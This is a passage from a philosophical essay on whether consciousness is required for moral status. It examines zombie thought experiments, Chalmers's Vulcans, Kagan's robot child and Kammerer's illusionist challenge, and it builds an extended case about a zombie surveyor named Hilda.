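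Chalmers replies differently to this kind of objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He says that we are acquainted with our experiences, and that their mere presence in the right physical setting is enough to give us thoughts about them and justify our beliefs about them, even if they cause nothing. A defender could add that we have to look at a picture to be aware of it, but we don't become aware of a headache by looking at it. The difference is real, but "acquaintance" seems mainly to name the relation that Kirk wants explained. Kirk's argument leaves defenders with an unexplained relation between thoughts and experiences, which is awkward but not contradictory.

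This view would be just as awkward in ethics. If the only thing a human has that a zombie lacks is as remote from her thoughts as pictures on the soles of her feet, it is unclear why a driver should sacrifice five zombies to save her.

### What a zombie means when it says that it hurts

Thomas (1996), in *Zombie Killer*, asks whether a zombie's claim to be conscious is true, false or neither. He thinks each answer creates a problem for believers in zombies.

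If the zombie's claim to be conscious is false, the zombie is either lying or honestly mistaken. Systematic lying would require inner workings different from ours, which a functional duplicate can't have. The zombie would also have to know when to lie, and philosophers can raise puzzles about experience in everyday words. In one puzzle, Mary, a colour scientist, knows all the physical facts about colour before she sees any, and the question is whether she learns something new when she first sees red. Words such as "see", "red" and "know" wouldn't alert a zombie to lie. Thomas thinks an honest mistake is no more plausible, because mistakes normally come from thinking less well and the zombie thinks exactly as well as its human twin. If a zombie can be mistaken about being conscious, perhaps we can be too.

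A zombie's claim to have qualia might be true if its words had slightly different meanings from ours. But its word "qualia" would then have to refer to some zombie version of qualia, and zombies are supposed to have no version of them. The remaining option is that the claim is meaningless. Thomas thinks it would be hard to limit this to what zombies say about their own consciousness. "I have a jabberwock in my pocket" is false, not meaningless, and a zombie that says "I believe I have qualia" is presumably right that it believes this. Someone could hold that nothing a zombie says means anything, because meaning requires consciousness. Thomas allows that the philosopher John Searle might consistently take this view, but finds it hard to believe of a creature whose conversation always fits the situation as well as ours. The view would also weaken the moral argument, since a zombie whose words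 meant nothing would presumably have no real hopes or beliefs either.

The argument is weakest on honest mistakes. Two equally careful collectors may own indistinguishable paintings, one an original and the other a forgery. If both call their paintings genuine, the owner of the forgery is wrong only through bad luck. A zombie could be wrong about its consciousness in the same way. Chalmers would add that our experiences give us evidence that the zombie lacks. The zombie would say exactly the same, which is uncomfortable but, again, not contradictory. Thomas himself notes that some philosophers would welcome the conclusion that we could be wrong about being conscious.

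Tanney (2004), in *On the Conceptual, Psychological, and Moral Status of Zombies*, goes further than the functionalists. She argues, on both explanatory and moral grounds, that it would be unprincipled to withhold mental descriptions from any creature that behaves like us and would continue to do so, however different it is internally. She says her argument depends on reminders of how we ordinarily defend saying that someone is conscious or wants something, and not on behaviourism, a verificationist theory of meaning or philosophical intuitions.

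Suppose a neighbour scalds her hand, screams and runs for the tap. We say she does this because she is in pain, and we help her. If asked how we know, we mention the scald and the scream, and nobody expects us to have examined her brain. It would be strange and cruel to refuse to say that she is in pain because of what she might be made of. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will reject the order of the moral argument, in which we first settle that the zombie has no experience and only then ask how to treat it.

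This is a powerful reason not to treat anyone we actually meet as a zombie. But our grounds for saying that someone is in pain are not obviously what makes it true. Zombie stories stipulate that the zombie has no experience, and a defender can agree that anyone who met one ought to believe it was conscious and help it. Someone who agrees with Tanney may doubt that the stipulation means anything if it could never affect how we explain and help people. Her conclusion also applies to the machine that looks up stored responses, and many functionalists would hesitate to say that such a machine can suffer.

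### Bare and rich duplicates

A zombie scenario can be coherent and still be underdescribed. In *Zombies, duplicates, and theories of consciousness*, Frankish distinguishes two things people might imagine when they hear "physical duplicate". A bare duplicate has all of a person's physical properties and no others. A rich duplicate also has whatever normally accompanies those properties under the actual laws of nature. To imagine a zombie, we have to imagine a bare duplicate and let the laws of nature vary. Frankish compares this to imagining duplicate fire that doesn't burn or duplicate cyanide that isn't poisonous.

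The distinction matters because physicalists and many dualists agree about rich duplicates. Physicalists think consciousness is physical, so even a bare duplicate has it. Dualists who think laws of nature connect consciousness to the brain expect a rich duplicate to be conscious, but not necessarily a bare one. If people say a duplicate would be conscious, we therefore learn little about which view they hold unless we know which kind of duplicate they had in mind. Frankish suspects that the word "duplicate" suggests the rich kind, which might have affected Fischer and Sytsma's experiments on the word "zombie". He also thinks that even if people clearly judged that bare duplicates would lack consciousness, this would show only how they conceive of consciousness. We would need a further reason to think they conceive of it accurately.

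The trolley cases face a related problem, because the human and the zombies lie on tracks in the same world. If the laws of that world give rise to experience in the human, they should do the same in zombies who are physically just like her. Thomas likewise thinks that strict duplicates require an entire zombie world and only looser equivalents could live alongside us. An author can therefore either suppose that the laws make exceptions for certain bodies, or make the zombies out of something else, such as Chalmers's silicon. Silicon zombies differ from the human in material as well as experience, though few people would think that the material matters morally in itself.

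A typical vignette describes a being just like you but without experience and asks whether it matters. That leaves several things open:

| Left open | How it could affect the verdict |
|---|---|
| How the zombie works inside | A reader who pictures a machine with stored responses may be reacting to its lack of thought |
| Whether the actual laws of nature hold | A reader who keeps the actual laws may have to change the zombie's body to explain why it isn't conscious |
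| Whether experience affects what humans do | If it does, something else must do its work in the zombie, and the reader has to guess what |
| Whether the zombie really has beliefs and hopes | Someone may care about crushed hopes but not about states that merely do the same work |
| Whether the zombie could become conscious | The consciousness requirement asks only for the capacity, so a zombie that could acquire experience tomorrow may seem more like a person under anaesthetic |
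| How anyone knows that it has no experience | A reader who isn't sure may spare the zombie just in case |

No thought experiment specifies every detail. Most trolley cases leave out whether the five people on the track have children, and that rarely undermines them. An omission matters only if it could change the verdict, and adding a sentence can usually fix it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Stoljar thinks we probably don't know all the physical facts relevant to consciousness. If one of the unknown facts guarantees that we are conscious, someone who thinks she has imagined a physical zombie has left that fact out without realising it. This is a serious problem for the argument against physicalism, but a less serious one for the moral argument. A being that lacks only some undiscovered feature of matter might still be close enough to us for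 Chalmers's purposes.

### Who has to produce the contradiction?

Chalmers says he can find no contradiction in the description of a zombie, though he recognises that he could be wrong. Defenders can fairly ask critics to produce a contradiction. Critics have good reason to try because, as Cottrell notes, a persuasive case that zombies are inconceivable would undermine the idea of an "explanatory gap" between the physical facts and experience, and would allow for a functional account of consciousness like Dennett's.

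Chalmers also gives a positive argument that zombies are conceivable. He imagines a system in which tiny people do the work of a brain's neurons, and he assumes only that this system could conceivably lack consciousness, not that it would. If it could, he argues, replacing the tiny people with neurons shouldn't make the lack of consciousness inconceivable. Most functionalists think the system would be conscious, but to block the argument they would have to claim that anyone who doubts this is contradicting herself, which is hard to believe.

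Critics have mostly shown that the idea of zombies has uncomfortable consequences, not that it is contradictory. Dennett compares believing in zombies to believing in epiphenomenal gremlins, which would have no effects on anything. We can tell that believing in such gremlins would be silly only because we understand what they are supposed to be. Hardly anyone thinks that zombies exist either, so the comparison does little to show that zombies are inconceivable.

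A posteriori physicalists agree with the defenders that zombies are conceivable, but think they are impossible. Brian Loar explains how both can be true by distinguishing two kinds of concept. We recognise pain by having it, and we think about brain states through a theory. The two concepts may pick out the same property, even though we could not learn this just by reflecting on them. A functionalist who thinks we discovered what pain is, much as we discovered what water is, can likewise hold that functional zombies are conceivable but impossible.

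In *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, Birch (2022) considers a materialism that is dualist only about concepts, together with the principle that conscious interests deserve higher moral priority. He leaves open whether non-conscious beings can have moral status, so materialists still face that question. A posteriori physicalists do have to ask whether an impossible case can be evidence in ethics, but that is a separate worry from incoherence.

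Defenders can also say that a zombie might be hard to imagine without being impossible. Nobody can picture a thousand-sided figure clearly enough to tell it from one with a thousand and one sides, but both are geometrically possible. Perhaps Dennett's students imagined zombies badly. This reply is more useful to opponents of physicalism than to defenders of the moral argument, because opponents of physicalism need the description to be coherent, whether or not anyone can picture what it describes. A reader's moral verdict about zombies, however, is a reaction to whatever she imagines. If she imagined a creature that never dreads pain, her verdict is weak evidence about zombies, even if zombies are coherent.

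### What people would be judging if zombies made no sense

If critics are right that the description of a functional or physical zombie is contradictory, people who answer questions about whether to save one must be judging some other being. Most likely, that being lacks some of our functions. They may picture a creature that flinches but doesn't remember the pain, or one that talks about its daughter without caring what happens to her. Such a creature may matter less than a person. But because it lacks these capacities as well as experience, we can't tell from people's judgements which of the two makes the moral difference.

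If Marcus is right, some readers may be judging an ordinary conscious person whose mind they have failed to imagine, rather than a zombie. Drivers in heavy traffic sometimes forget that there are people in the cars ahead, but nobody takes this as evidence about those people's moral worth.

Even if zombies are incoherent or underdescribed, consciousness could still matter to moral status. A functionalist can accept that moral status requires consciousness and add that anything that works the way we do is conscious. But she can't accept an argument that denies moral status to a functional duplicate of a human for lacking experience, since she thinks the duplicate is as conscious as we are.

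## Whether the verdict survives a full description of the zombie's preferences and agency

Even if nobody finds a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, a reader may judge that a zombie doesn't matter only because she knows almost nothing about it. She might change her mind if she learned what it was trying to do with its life. One way to test this is to keep the choice the same and describe the zombie more fully each time.

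Suppose a driver is running late and can save an hour by taking a farm track. A zombie is stuck on the track, and driving on will kill it. No conscious being knows the zombie or will miss it. Unlike in the trolley cases, no conscious life is at risk, so anyone who thinks the driver should turn back for the zombie's own sake believes it has some moral status.

### From "zombie" to surveyor

At first the driver knows only that the thing on the track is "a zombie". Readers who know the philosophical definition will gather that it has no experience, but they could still picture a corpse, and most would presumably drive on. That answer gives little support to defenders of the zombie verdict, though critics can't fault it, since running over the kind of zombie found in films seems sensible.

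In the second description, the zombie is an exact physical duplicate of Hilda, a 46-year-old surveyor, except that it has no experience. This rules out picturing the zombie as a corpse, a body with a vacant stare or a machine that looks up stored responses. If a defender still says "drive on", they are judging a case in which, by stipulation, only experience is missing. A critic can object that the word "duplicate" is also misleading, because a duplicate key is a spare and we mind less about losing spares. To avoid this, the description can say that the zombie had parents and a childhood, has always been called Hilda, and has never met the woman it matches. The pronoun can also affect the reader's judgment, since "it" suggests a thing and "she" suggests a person. The critic can add that the duplicate has everything in the surveyor's life that doesn't depend on experience, but that few readers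 will work out what this includes.

### What Hilda wants

The third description lists the zombie's beliefs and plans. Hilda is restoring a wooden boat and plans to launch it in June. She thinks her brother, also a zombie, drinks too much, and she has promised to take him to a clinic on Thursday. She wants to go on living, mostly because of the boat and her brother. Readers can no longer assume that she has no plans her death would interrupt. If the driver takes the shortcut, he has to answer Dennett's question of why her crushed hopes should matter less than a conscious person's.

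A defender's answer will depend on whether the list is literally true. Either Hilda wants to launch the boat, or she merely has an inner state that makes her behave as though she did. Both possibilities are problems for the argument from the zombie verdict to the consciousness requirement.

One possibility is that Hilda really wants to finish the boat. Smithies quotes, but rejects, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's theory that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. Hilda seals the hull because she believes this will keep the water out, so on this theory she wants a boat that floats, as any human boatbuilder does. A human's wish to finish a boat gives the driver some reason not to kill that person. Hilda, unlike the human, feels nothing, but a defender of the verdict still has to explain why that difference means her wish gives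 the driver no reason at all.

Charles Siewert has argued that a zombie twin of his could not satisfy its desires. When he wants the sun on his cheeks, he wants the feeling, which the twin will never have. Levy replies that this is no reason to think the twin doesn't matter. People also have desires they will never satisfy and regretfully set aside, such as Levy's own desire to play football for Arsenal. Few of the desires on Hilda's list are for feelings, either. She wants her brother to stop drinking, and he might. Siewert's objection may even help the critic, because if a lifetime of frustrated desire is bad for the twin, things can go badly for a zombie.

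Siewert could say that our other desires include a desire for certain feelings, such as warmth towards a friend. Levy doubts that introspection can reliably tell us this, and suggests that some of the feelings we value may not need to be conscious. He cites Capgras syndrome and prosopagnosia. People with Capgras syndrome think that an impostor has replaced someone they know well, apparently because they no longer have the usual emotional response to a familiar face. People with prosopagnosia have that response but can't recognise the face or use the response to work out whose it is, which suggests that the response isn't conscious. A zombie could have a response like that, but it falls far short of the warmth of a friendship, and Levy offers his suggestion only as a possibility.

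The other possibility is that Hilda doesn't believe or want anything. In a 2012 paper, *The Mental Lives of Zombies*, Smithies grants for the sake of argument that functional zombies are conceivable and that they have inner states that represent the world. Human vision seems to include similar states, which guide action but play no part in what people see. In the Titchener illusion, people see a coin as larger or smaller than it is, yet when they reach for it their fingers open to the right width. But Smithies argues that a belief must also play a part in reasoning, by making some conclusions rational and others irrational. He argues that only states whose content can appear in conscious judgement can do that, so zombies have no beliefs and do not reason.

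To support this, Smithies adapts an example about grammar. A woman believes that if a certain grammatical rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. The part of her brain that processes language uses the rule, but she never consciously judges that it holds. If the stored rule led her to conclude that Chomsky was mistaken, her conclusion would be irrational. Smithies infers that no amount of functional connection can turn the stored rule into a belief.

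The example doesn't show that Hilda can't reason, because the woman presumably can't report the rule either, or check it against other things she knows. So she lacks access consciousness of the rule as well as any experience of judging that it holds. Hilda can report every belief on her list, and she revises them when her brother surprises her. Smithies would need a case in which a belief is fully available for report and criticism but irrational to use because no experience goes with it. The obvious example is a zombie, and people disagree about zombies.

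Smithies also links rationality to critical reflection. On his view, a belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive idealised reflection. Reflection draws on introspection, which he thinks reaches only conscious states and states tied to them. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd defended a similar view in a 2018 book but later came to doubt the consciousness requirement. He replies that a zombie could have a capacity that works just as introspection does in us, and that people seem to adjust their beliefs and actions rationally without introspecting.

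If Smithies is right, the zombie verdict may be true, but it is weaker evidence that experience matters morally. Hilda now lacks belief and reasoning as well as experience, and a reader who tells the driver to carry on could be responding to any of these absences. A defender might reply that experience is still what fundamentally matters, because thought depends on it. But Lee's point about atoms applies here too, since experience could be essential to thought and still matter only because thought does.

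Denying that Hilda has beliefs and desires doesn't settle the moral question either. In 1996 Chalmers described a "pseudobelief" that would resemble belief in most important respects without involving consciousness. We could say Hilda has pseudobeliefs and, by extension, a pseudodesire to see her brother sober. The driver would still need to know whether he may run over someone who has kept a promise because of a pseudodesire.

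Smithies would say that he may, because a being that never feels attracted or averse to anything has no reason to act, and nothing is good or bad for it. The radio case is meant to show this. Unlike the man with the radios, Hilda thinks her projects are worthwhile, but Smithies replies that such a belief can't give her a reason to act. If the belief is unjustified, it justifies nothing, and if it is justified, it only passes on the justification it got from somewhere else.

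Chalmers answers that the same argument would apply to beliefs about mathematics, which presumably don't all need support from something outside belief. If they do, intuitions about numbers provide that support, and intuitions about value might support our beliefs about value in the same way. Mogensen makes a similar point and adds that we can learn what is valuable from other people. These replies weaken Smithies's case considerably, but they help Hilda only if she can have justified beliefs, so a defender of Smithies's case who accepts his 2012 paper can still resist them.

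### A robot child and its mother

In the fourth description, Hilda speaks. She tells the driver that she would like to finish the boat, that her brother won't go to the clinic without her, and that the long way round would add only an hour to his trip. When he objects that he is late for a wedding, she agrees that this matters and offers to ring ahead and explain. Readers can no longer treat her preferences as a figure of speech, like a gardener's remark that a plant wants light, because she can state her reasons and weigh them against his. But her plea may also move readers for reasons unrelated to whether she matters.

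In a 2019 book on animal ethics, Shelly Kagan describes a scientist from Earth studying a species of intelligent robots that feel nothing. The scientist has captured a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother rushes up and begs for its life, angrily insisting that nobody has the right to treat her child as a thing. Kagan has no doubt that it would be wrong to dissect the child. He thinks it is enough that the robots are agents with plans and hopes for their own lives.

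Kriegel thinks one would have to be "seriously confused" to agree. He complains that Kagan tells the story using words for experience, such as "desperately", "angry" and "emotional". He also thinks it relies on our habit of reading feelings into any creature that behaves as the mother does. In his view, someone merely rearranges the inside of a collection of metal plates, and nobody can harm metal plates.

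The complaint about wording is fair, since a reader who has just met a desperate mother may well forget that she feels nothing. But "metal plates" is slanted too. If somebody described surgery only as rearranging the inside of a collection of cells, we would forget that there was a patient. Kriegel's conclusion is also about harm, while Kagan's is about wrongdoing, and an act might wrong someone without harming them.

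Hilda speaks calmly and avoids emotional words, but readers still tend to project feelings onto anyone who talks. In *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter notes that some video-game characters beg players not to kill them and asks whether it is wrong to play. Hardly anyone thinks it is. But the game's designers wrote those pleas, and the characters have no plans for the player to interrupt. Hilda would have wanted to launch her boat even if she had never met the driver. Her plea therefore matters mainly as evidence of what she was already trying to do, and a reader who becomes sympathetic only when she starts talking has some reason to distrust that change.

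Levy thinks that nobody is entitled to be as confident as Kriegel, and suspects that dissecting the robot child would wrong it and its mother almost as much as dissecting a biological child would. The disagreement is hard to settle by retelling the story, because Kagan and Kriegel both know that the robots feel nothing and still disagree about what the scientist may do.

### Vulcans, and a zombie that knows it is one

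So far, Hilda would have claimed to be conscious if asked, as any exact duplicate of a human would. In the fifth description, she knows that she has no experience and tells the driver so. She says that being run over won't hurt and that she has never enjoyed working on the boat, but that she thinks it is worth finishing and would like to finish it. Nobody can now dismiss her request as a confused report of suffering. But a being that denies having experience can't be physically identical to a human who insists on having it, so the defender can no longer compare Hilda with a human who differs from her only in having experience.

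A defender of the verdict will say Hilda has just admitted that there is nobody for the driver to harm. A critic will say she has told the driver that she lacks consciousness but wants several things, and that lacking consciousness doesn't make those wants irrelevant. Comparing her with a being that is conscious but just as dispassionate helps to decide between these views.

Chalmers calls such beings Vulcans, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan sees, hears and consciously thinks, but has no pleasant or unpleasant experiences. It may still want to advance science or help its family, because it judges these things important. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's travel. He notes that neuroscientists distinguish the brain's systems for wanting from its systems for liking, and that each can apparently operate without the other. This makes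 it easier to believe that a being could have desires without pleasant or unpleasant feelings.

Chalmers also argues from the case of people whose feelings are very faint. If such people matter about as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why going from faint feelings to none should make an enormous moral difference. If they matter much less, then so do real people who feel joy and sorrow less strongly than most, a view he considers monstrous.

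Luke Roelofs tries to explain why Vulcans matter and zombies don't. According to Roelofs, only beings with interests have moral status, interests must be able to motivate the being that has them, and this kind of motivation requires consciousness. Moral status therefore depends on motivating consciousness, meaning any experience that presents a being with reasons to act. A Vulcan has it when it consciously judges that a cure for malaria would be good. Roelofs allows that we can empathise with a zombie but says this would be a mistake, because zombies claim to feel things they don't.

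Shepherd replies with the Z-Vulcan, a zombie version of a Vulcan that isn't deluded about itself. It knows that it has no feelings, so it asks us to consider its goals, values and plans instead, as a Vulcan would. Shepherd can't find a good reason why we would owe empathy to the Vulcan but not to the Z-Vulcan, so he rejects the claim that the relevant kind of motivation requires consciousness. By the fifth description, Hilda is more or less a Z-Vulcan.

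The Z-Vulcan is a good answer to the charge of delusion. Roelofs could still say that empathising means imagining someone's experience, and that Hilda, however honest, has no experience to imagine. That may be true of empathy in the strict sense, but the driver can understand that Hilda wants to keep a promise to her brother without imagining being her. If she were a Vulcan, he could correctly imagine how the sky looked to her as she lay on the track, but it is hard to believe that this would give him his reason to stop.

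One response is to deny that Vulcans have moral status, as Smithies does, since his argument about attraction and aversion applies to them as much as to zombies. He thinks nobody can explain why zombies lack moral status without excluding Vulcans as well. Readers who agree with him about Vulcans will find his position simpler than Chalmers's, because a single condition explains both cases. But anyone who would never run over a Vulcan to save an hour has a reason to reject that condition, and then needs another explanation of why Hilda lacks moral status.

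### What a zombie might have instead

Levy suspects that many such explanations attribute to phenomenal consciousness what access consciousness could explain. Kriegel and the philosopher Diane O'Leary, for instance, argue that conscious beings have a special dignity or claim to respect because only they can have their own experiences. Levy replies that a thought is as private as a pain, whether or not the thought feels like anything. If he is thinking about giraffes, nobody else will know unless he tells them.

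Levy finds the same slip in an example from Gwen Bradford. A prisoner wants his children to flourish, and they do, but he has no way of finding out. Bradford says that he would be much better off if he were consciously aware of their success. Levy agrees, but points out that what the prisoner lacks is information, which a zombie could also receive.

Siewert suggests that we make our words our own, and become answerable for them, by experiencing our endorsement of them. Levy imagines a man, Donald, whose experience comes and goes while his thinking continues as normal. Donald makes a series of racist remarks, all in character, and stands by each of them. It would be absurd to hold him responsible only for the remarks he made while he was having experiences.

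Levy is persuasive about each of these cases. However, if thinking about giraffes is as private as being in pain, one could equally conclude that privacy never explained why pain matters. Levy grants that pain is bad largely because of how it feels, and he doesn't deny that experience can be enough for moral status. He has shown that several popular arguments fail to show that it is necessary. A critic would still have to say which of Hilda's abilities could give her moral status.

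Shepherd suggests that the best explanation of why Vulcans matter is that consciousness acquaints them with things of value. On one proposed test, you are acquainted with something if your awareness of it leaves you no room to doubt that it exists. A headache meets this test, but a sunset or a friend's courage doesn't clearly meet it, since you might be dreaming or mistaken about your friend. Vulcans have no pleasures or pains, so few of the things they care about will meet it. They mostly know what is valuable by inference or from what others tell them, and a zombie that can know anything can know it in those ways too. For example, Hilda can know that her brother's recovery is worth a day's inconvenience.

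Knowledge alone seems too little, because a being could know which things were valuable and do nothing about them. Shepherd therefore adds the ability to plan using that knowledge, and he says a critic could also appeal directly to agency. If Vulcans matter because they pursue goals, anyone who excludes zombies has to say either that agency requires experience or that agency counts only in a being that has experience. The first claim is hard to defend for someone who thinks that zombies are conceivable and act for reasons, and Shepherd finds the second ad hoc. He thinks a reasonable person could still believe that moral status requires consciousness or even feeling.

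Mogensen offers a more developed account of why agency might matter. He imagines a being called Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges fairly accurately what is worthwhile, understands her situation, and acts on her judgements, free from manipulation. Nothing in this description implies that she has feelings. Mogensen argues that most plausible theories of well-being require feelings of some kind, so it may be impossible to benefit or harm her, but he thinks we could still wrong her.

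One reason is that we can wrong humans without setting back their well-being. If you secretly add meat to your vegan housemate's lentil stew because you think she needs the protein, you wrong her even if you are right. This holds even if she avoids meat only for the animals' sake, so the wrong doesn't depend on her view of what is good for her. Mogensen concludes that people have a claim to run their own lives that is separate from their claim to have those lives go well. A being with no well-being could still have a claim to run its own life.

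Mogensen's other reason concerns killing. He asks whether it would be permissible to destroy any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry, and like Chalmers on Vulcans, he is inclined to find this monstrous. He also notes that killing a depressed person against her wishes seems no less wrong than killing a happy one, although the happy person presumably loses more. Respect for autonomy would explain both judgements.

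This would give the driver a reason to spare Hilda, but it wouldn't settle every question about her. Mogensen thinks that duties to help depend much more on well-being than do duties not to interfere. We may owe something to a person who asks for money to buy food, but not to one who would rather have it for her church, even if the church matters more to her than food. Someone could therefore refuse to run Hilda over but still throw their only lifejacket to a conscious human rather than to Hilda.

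Artemis can be conscious, however, and Mogensen's argument doesn't show that a non-conscious being could have the same claim. A defender could treat consciousness as an enabling condition, so that autonomy generates duties only if its owner is conscious. Mogensen worries that this looks like prejudice, because the same interference would then wrong one agent but not another who was equally capable of objecting to it. Lee answers that charge by arguing that no non-conscious thing clearly has interests, but this is less help here because Mogensen claims that autonomy deserves respect even in a being without well-being. A defender therefore needs to deny that Hilda is autonomous.

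Some theories hold that a mental state is conscious if it is available throughout the mind, or if the mind also represents itself as being in that state. Mogensen thinks that self-government plausibly needs both sorts of organisation, so any autonomous being might turn out to be conscious. But these theories also imply that an exact functional duplicate of a human would be conscious. The original Hilda could not exist, then, and her later, more candid self would probably be wrong about herself.

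Mogensen is more attracted to an argument from perception. A person with blindsight can't see anything in part of her visual field, but when pressed she will often guess correctly what object is there. She doesn't seem justified in believing that the object is there, and a natural explanation is that she has no visual experience of it. If justified belief generally depends on experience in this way, zombies can't be rational, and so they can't be autonomous.

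The blindsight example has the same weakness as the grammar example. A person with blindsight doesn't spontaneously reach for the glass of water or mention it, so the information is missing from much of her thinking as well as from her experience. Hilda would see the glass, in the functional sense, and drink from it. Many people will still feel that she has no justification for believing the glass is there, but the blindsight case does little to show that they are right.

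### Is Chalmers's answer principled?

Chalmers has the intuition that a Vulcan's desires are enough for moral status, but he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie's desires. The obvious worry is that he counts a desire when its owner is conscious and ignores the same desire when its owner isn't, even though the desire involves no pleasant or unpleasant feeling in either case.

Chalmers's position makes more sense given another of his cases, a pure thinker that has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy but no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He is inclined to think that killing it would be about as serious as killing a human. If so, conscious thought can give a being moral status without any desires, and a Vulcan would matter even if it stopped wanting things. Chalmers suggests that the Vulcan's status comes from conscious thought and the conscious experience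 of acting. On that view, its status never came from its desires, so he doesn't need to explain why a desire loses its moral force in a zombie.

That is a consistent view, but it makes part of the original description of Vulcans irrelevant. Chalmers introduces them as beings who want to advance science and help those around them. Many readers will have sided with the Vulcans for that reason, and may feel differently if those goals are removed. In one version of Smithies's blob case, the blob can think about the red things drifting past but doesn't care about them or about its own survival, and Smithies finds it highly implausible that anything could be good or bad for it. A reader who agrees with him about the blob and with Chalmers about the Vulcan probably does care about the Vulcan's goals, so she will find it harder to dismiss Hilda's.

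A parallel to Chalmers's argument from faint feelings also raises a problem for a view he is somewhat attracted to, that conscious thought is both necessary and sufficient for full moral status. Suppose that Hilda has one conscious thought a day, lasting a second, and otherwise lives as before. On this view she would matter as much as any human, but without that daily second she might not matter at all. If losing a faint trace of feeling could not plausibly make such a difference, it is hard to see why losing a faint trace of thought should.

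Chalmers could reply that a being that loses its last feeling can still have other experiences, whereas a being that loses its last experience has no point of view left. But Smithies can respond that a being that loses its last feeling goes from caring about something, however faintly, to caring about nothing. Both views identify a loss after which no one is left who can be wronged, but for Chalmers it is the loss of all experience, and for Smithies it is the loss of all feeling.

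Chalmers can explain why he treats the two cases differently, but only by assuming that a being must have experiences to be wronged. Someone who already accepts that assumption can consistently tell the driver to go ahead under all five descriptions. A reader who first said "drive on" but hesitated after hearing about the boat and the brother has no such reason to return to her first answer, because Hilda was just as unconscious in the first description as in the later ones.

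## Whether the intuition rests on a mistaken picture of experience

A reader who knows all about Hilda's boat and her brother may still tell the driver to go ahead because of what she has learned from her own life. When she burns her hand, it is obvious to her that something bad is happening, and it seems bad because of how it feels. Nothing has ever felt like anything to Hilda. This reader may have imagined the zombie perfectly well, and if she is making a mistake, it may be about her own experience.

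Kammerer (2022), in *Ethics without sentience*, argues that physicalists should suspect that the intuition rests on a mistaken picture of experience. He starts from how certain we are that pain is bad. People have been badly wrong about the value of other things. Most ancient Greeks seem to have thought that slavery was not bad in itself, and Kant thought that masturbation was very bad. But nobody seems to need a moral theory to find out that a burn is bad, because paying attention to the pain seems to be enough. We care much less about states we don't feel. If an anaesthetised patient's brain goes into some state close to pain during surgery, we treat that as a curiosity.

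Kammerer's main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mind is nothing over and above physical processes.
2. Introspection, or attention to our own mental states, presents experience as something else, for example as simple, non-physical and immediately known.
3. So experience is not what introspection presents it as being.
4. Our main reason for thinking that experience has a special worth is that introspection seems to show this, most clearly with pain.
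5. If introspection misrepresents what experience is, we can't trust it about what experience is worth.
6. So our main reason for thinking that experience has a special worth is undermined, or at least much weaker than it seemed.

Kammerer assumes physicalism and invites readers who reject it to treat the rest of the argument as conditional on it. A physicalist who accepts the argument up to the third step can say that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, which is Kammerer's own view, or that it exists but is a physical process, such as the brain sharing information widely, that seems quite different from the inside. Either way, the conclusion is only that we have lost a reason to think experience has a special worth, which it might still have.

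Kammerer compares this to the case of someone who thinks we must obey God and then learns that "God" is really a group of aliens running a simulation. The word can still refer to something, but the believer wanted to obey because God was perfectly good, and that reason is gone. Kammerer also suspects that the conviction about experience arose in two steps. People first saw badness in the predator and goodness in the cool drink. When they came to doubt that values could exist out in the world, they moved them into pains and pleasures, where it seemed that values could be exactly as they appeared. If that history is right, it gives a debunking explanation of the conviction.

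Physicalist illusionists who deny that phenomenal consciousness exists must either give up the claim that moral status requires it or conclude that nobody has moral status. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) reason that if nothing is conscious in the relevant sense and some things have moral status, then consciousness can't be necessary for moral status.

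To imagine a zombie, a reader has to subtract experience from a person, and Kammerer thinks the reader's concept of experience comes from introspection. If introspection misdescribes experience, so does the concept, and conclusions reached by applying it are suspect too. The main argument would then apply to the zombie verdict, even though the verdict is a judgement about an imagined case and not a report of introspection. *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (Dung, 2024) treats comparisons between conscious and non-conscious beings as a separate source of support for the importance of experience, alongside introspection and fit with our other moral beliefs, but on Kammerer's view these comparisons would also depend on introspection.

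### Wrong about what pain is, right that it is bad?

Dung is willing to grant that introspection misleads us about the nature of experience, but he disputes the fifth step, which infers that it also misleads us about the value of experience. Introspection gets plenty right, as when someone knows that she is in pain or that she is seeing a red tomato. The errors that physicalists attribute to it all make experience look non-physical. "I am in pain" does not imply that experience is non-physical, and Dung thinks that "this is bad" doesn't either. He follows Luke Muehlhauser, who suggests that when your foot hurts, your judgement is roughly "Whatever this is, this is really bad". You can think that without any view about what "this" is, so your judgement can still be right if "this" turns out to be brain activity.

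In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) first replies that Dung defends too weak a claim. Dung's stated claim is that some experiences contribute to value or moral status in their own right. Kammerer was attacking the stronger claim that experiences matter in a way that the most similar unfelt states do not. Men have rights, but it does not follow that they have rights women lack. Likewise, a felt pain could be bad without being worse than its nearest unfelt counterpart. The zombie verdict requires the stronger claim, because on that verdict a human and a duplicate without experience differ greatly in how much they matter.

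He gives three reasons for thinking that the doubt does spread to value. One is that a single mistake can undermine great certainty. Someone who treats the Bible as a rough historical source need not change her mind much when she finds a mistake in it, but someone who takes it to be the infallible word of God should be shaken. Another is that, according to physicalists, introspection wrongly presents our experiences as immediately known, and this apparent immediacy is probably why its judgements about pain seemed beyond doubt. Similarly, if you trusted a person because of a letter of recommendation, you should trust them less when you learn that the letter is false.

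Dung groups "this is bad" with "I am in pain", since neither implies that experience is non-physical. Kammerer's remaining reason for rejecting this grouping is that "this matters in a way that nothing unfelt could" sets experience apart from everything else, just as "this is not physical" does. Telling pain from the smell of hot chocolate, by contrast, only distinguishes one experience from another. He admits that an opponent could keep proposing other groupings, and that it remains an open question how much justification we lose.

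### Testing the step on a burnt hand

A mistake about what something is undermines a judgement about its value only if the judgement relied on the mistake, so grouping judgements by resemblance won't settle which ones are undermined. If a collector learns that her Vermeer is a forgery, she has to give up her belief that it would fetch millions, but she can still think the light on the milk jug is beautiful.

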